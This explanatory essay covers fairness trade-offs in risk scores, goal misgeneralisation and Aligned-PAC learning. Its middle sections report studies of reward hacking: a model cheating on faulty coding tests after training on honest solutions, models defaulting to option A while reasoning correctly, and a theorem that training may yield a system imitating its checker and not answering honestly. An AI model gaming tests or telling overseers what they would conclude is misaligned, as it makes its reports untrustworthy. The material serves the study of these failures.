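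A court can choose which measure to leave unequal, but to give Black defendants the same false positive rate as White defendants while keeping positive predictive value equal, the score would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders. Chouldechova suggests that it may be better in some cases to let predictive value differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Better information also helps, since nobody in either group is wrongly flagged when predictive value is 1.

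### Thin records and unjust causes

A model can have worse information about one group even when the labels are perfect. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a need of 10 and half have a need of 4. People in group a see doctors often, so the model can tell from their records which need each person has. People in group b have almost no records, so the best prediction for each of them is the average, 7. The scores are calibrated, because people who score 7 have an average need of 7. But a programme that admits everyone who scores above 8 will take everyone with a need of 10 in group a and nobody in group b.

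A better label can't make up for thin medical records, though a blood test might. The hospital algorithm may have had some of this problem too, since Obermeyer's team found that Black patients made fewer outpatient visits.

Sometimes a true difference between groups is the result of an injustice. For example, 90 per cent of one group might repay their loans but only 80 per cent of another, because employers long refused to hire people from the second group. A lender with accurate predictions will refuse a larger share of the second group, which makes it harder for them to start businesses or build up savings. Accuracy can also help such a group. If pollution has made one neighbourhood sicker, a care programme that measures illness correctly will send more help there.

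A critic could say the lender has the wrong target, and should predict what people would have repaid without the discrimination. This turns the complaint back into one about proxy error, but nobody can observe that target. It also leaves open what the lender should do about applicants who are currently less likely to repay.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system trains on a correct reward but learns a different goal that happened to fit the training cases. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random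 places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded exactly that, so e was zero in every level. The policy bound still holds, but only for the levels it averages over. In the training levels, getting the coin and running to the right both earned the full reward, so the agent had no incentive to learn one over the other.

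The agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had learned something about coins. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

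Language models can fail in the same way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 82 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model chose A 94 per cent of the time. Some larger models kept most of their accuracy.

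Some of the affected models could still do the maths. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5 3B worked out the right answer but then picked a wrong option on 66 per cent of the problems. A simpler check, comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave a figure of 19 per cent, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Further training on shuffled options repaired some models better than others. After this training, two of the three runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A about 84 per cent of the time on 50 questions from other subjects.

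### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Real training data usually contain some cases that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such cases a system needs. In one of their tasks, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore never correct this behaviour. In the experiments, ordinary training failed until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze task, 1 per cent was enough.

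Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained the mouse on the mazes where its regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, was highest. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so training uses those mazes more often. They prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum can't misgeneralise seriously on any mix of the mazes considered. In practice, all the versions of the method they tested worked in the corner task when 1 per cent of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a harder task, poor estimates of the best possible reward made one version worse than ordinary training. The method also needs a correct reward in the rare cases, where a learned reward model is least reliable.

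It would help to know in advance which wrong goal a system will learn. In one maze from the CoinRun study, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach one object or two in sequence, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored each object based on an agent's other choices, the scores correctly predicted in 90 per cent of cases which of two objects the agent would reach more often.

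Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the order of training, using a model with only a few variables. Their results suggest that goal misgeneralisation is partly predictable, though so far only for small agents in simple mazes.

### Can perfect feedback guarantee honesty?

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that is trained to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer checks its answers and makes no mistakes during training. The system could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would conclude. The two rules give the same answers until somebody submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

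One theorem shows that even when the feedback has no errors, training may produce a system that imitates the engineer instead of answering honestly, if it favours none of the rules that do equally well. The theorem doesn't estimate how often this happens. Real training methods do favour some rules over others, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the system instead of judging its answers. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system capable enough to do as well as possible on the feedback will imitate the engineer.

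A model can also learn bad habits from the reasoning that accompanies correct labels. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on coding problems, each with one faulty test. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and kept only its honest solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions without the instruction to cheat, and it cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Half of the written reasoning in the training data mentioned the tests, and in some of it the model considered cheating before deciding against it.

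Unlike in CoinRun, the training and test problems came from the same source. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the same training. The researchers say this effect is almost certainly not why current models hack rewards, but the result shows that checking only final answers can miss something training reinforces.

### When the average rises and a gap opens

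A system can learn exactly the right goal and still treat a group badly if that goal is a high average. Suppose everyone's outcome is 5, and a change would raise it to 7 for 80 per cent of people and lower it to 3 for the other 20 per cent. The average would rise to 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, so a policy that maximises average reward makes the change, even though it creates a gap of 4 between two groups that had equal outcomes.

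The conflict arises only if the two groups must share something, such as a limited number of places or a single style of answer. A chatbot that can answer each group differently could give 7 to the majority and leave the minority at 5. If the benefit were money, each member of the majority could give up half a point, which would bring the minority back to 5, but nobody can transfer the quality of a medical answer.

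One could reply that the reward was not the true one, because a true reward would include fairness. For example, the target could be the average minus half the gap between the two groups' averages. The change would then score 6.2 − 2 = 4.2, below 5, so the system would reject it.

But this target is no longer a sum over individual cases. The table compares four policies, the last of which tosses a coin for each person.

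| Policy | Average | Gap | Average minus half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Majority gets 7, minority gets 3 | 6.2 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Majority gets 3, minority gets 7 | 3.8 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Each person gets 3 or 7 by coin toss | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The coin toss is an equal mixture of the two policies above it. If each case were rewarded separately, the mixture would score halfway between them. Its plain average is 5, which is halfway between 6.2 and 3.8. With the gap included, the halfway point is 3.0, but the mixture scores 5. No reward for individual answers can reproduce this target, because the value of giving one person a 7 depends on what everybody else gets.

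This makes training and auditing harder. A developer has to know which group each user belongs to and estimate the gap from samples. Sampling error can then bias the target itself. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, whose theory of alignment also uses targets of this kind, give the example of a system that is allowed to fail in half of its cases and fails in exactly half. It doesn't exceed the limit, so a penalty equal to the square of any excess should be zero. But in a sample of k cases, the measured penalty averages 1/(8k), because samples with too many failures raise the average and the penalty can't go below zero in the others to offset them.

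The policy bound still holds if we define the error of a whole policy as its proxy value minus its true value, because the proof requires nothing more. But an auditor can't find that error by checking answers one at a time.

A heavier penalty on the gap creates another problem. If the target subtracts the whole gap instead of half of it, the policy that gives the majority 7 and the minority 3 scores 2.2. Giving everyone 3 scores 3, so the system would choose that policy, which makes the majority worse off without helping anyone.

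A developer can still sum over cases but give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a change moves 80 per cent of people from 5 to 7 and the other 20 per cent from 5 to 3. If an outcome of x counts as −1/x³, the change lowers the total, so the system rejects it. With a milder weighting, such as the logarithm of x, the system still accepts it. Giving bad outcomes extra weight protects people who are badly off, but it ignores which group they belong to. The total would be the same if the 20 per cent who lost were spread evenly over both groups.

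Minimising the worst regret doesn't settle whether to make the change either. If the only options are to make it or reject it, the worst regret is 2 points in both cases, because making it leaves the minority 2 points below the best it could have had, and rejecting it does the same to the majority.

### Many requirements in place of one target

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to replace a single objective with many separate requirements. They call this *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when success on a sample carries over to new cases. Each requirement is a proxy with three parts: a loss ℓ, which measures how badly a system does on a case; a distribution D of cases; and a limit τ on the average loss. The aim is to find a system h with the lowest probability of breaking a randomly chosen requirement,

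P[ E_D[ℓ(h, x)] > τ ].

For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit how far it departs from human driving on ordinary roads, and another might limit collisions in dangerous situations. Once the car meets the first requirement, driving even more like a human on ordinary roads can't make up for collisions. In the example with two groups, a developer could require an average outcome of at least 4.5 for each group. The change would violate that requirement for the minority, however small it was.

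Limits of this kind require good enough results in each group rather than equal ones, so they can avoid the conflict that Chouldechova found. For instance, a court could allow a false positive rate of at most 10 per cent and a false negative rate of at most 20 per cent in every group. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, at least 89 per cent of the people flagged would then have to be reoffenders. This is consistent with the identity, but the available records may not be good enough for predictions that accurate.

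The framework also separates whether a system meets the requirements it trained on from whether it meets others of the same kind. Let R be the average squared amount by which a system exceeds its limits, counting zero where it stays within them. The *mis-alignment gap* is R over all requirements minus R over the training ones. Suppose half of all requirements put the right answer at A, the other half shuffle the options, and each allows 25 per cent wrong answers. A model that trained only on the first kind and meets those requirements has a training R of zero. If it gets 69 per cent wrong when the options are shuffled, as Llama did, its gap is ½ × (0.69 − 0.25)² ≈ 0.10. Every label was correct, so the gap comes entirely from the failure to generalise.

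The gap can also be near zero when the proxies are wrong, because it only measures whether success carries over to other proxies. If every requirement relied on medical costs, a model could meet new requirements as easily as old ones and still miss the same sick people. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that all their guarantees depend on how well the chosen requirements represent what people want.

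Checking a finished system takes fairly few test cases. Suppose a developer tests it on 120 new requirements, drawn at random, with 35 cases for each and all losses on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5 per cent of all requirements, the chance that it passes every test is at most 5 per cent. These numbers don't depend on how large or complicated the system is. But a developer who changes the system in response to the results needs new requirements for the next check.

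Training is harder to guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a method that gives more weight to requirements the system keeps failing. The method assumes that one system could meet almost all the requirements by a margin, which may be false when groups compete for the same places. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. It is still an open question how many of those a system needs before it will also meet new ones.
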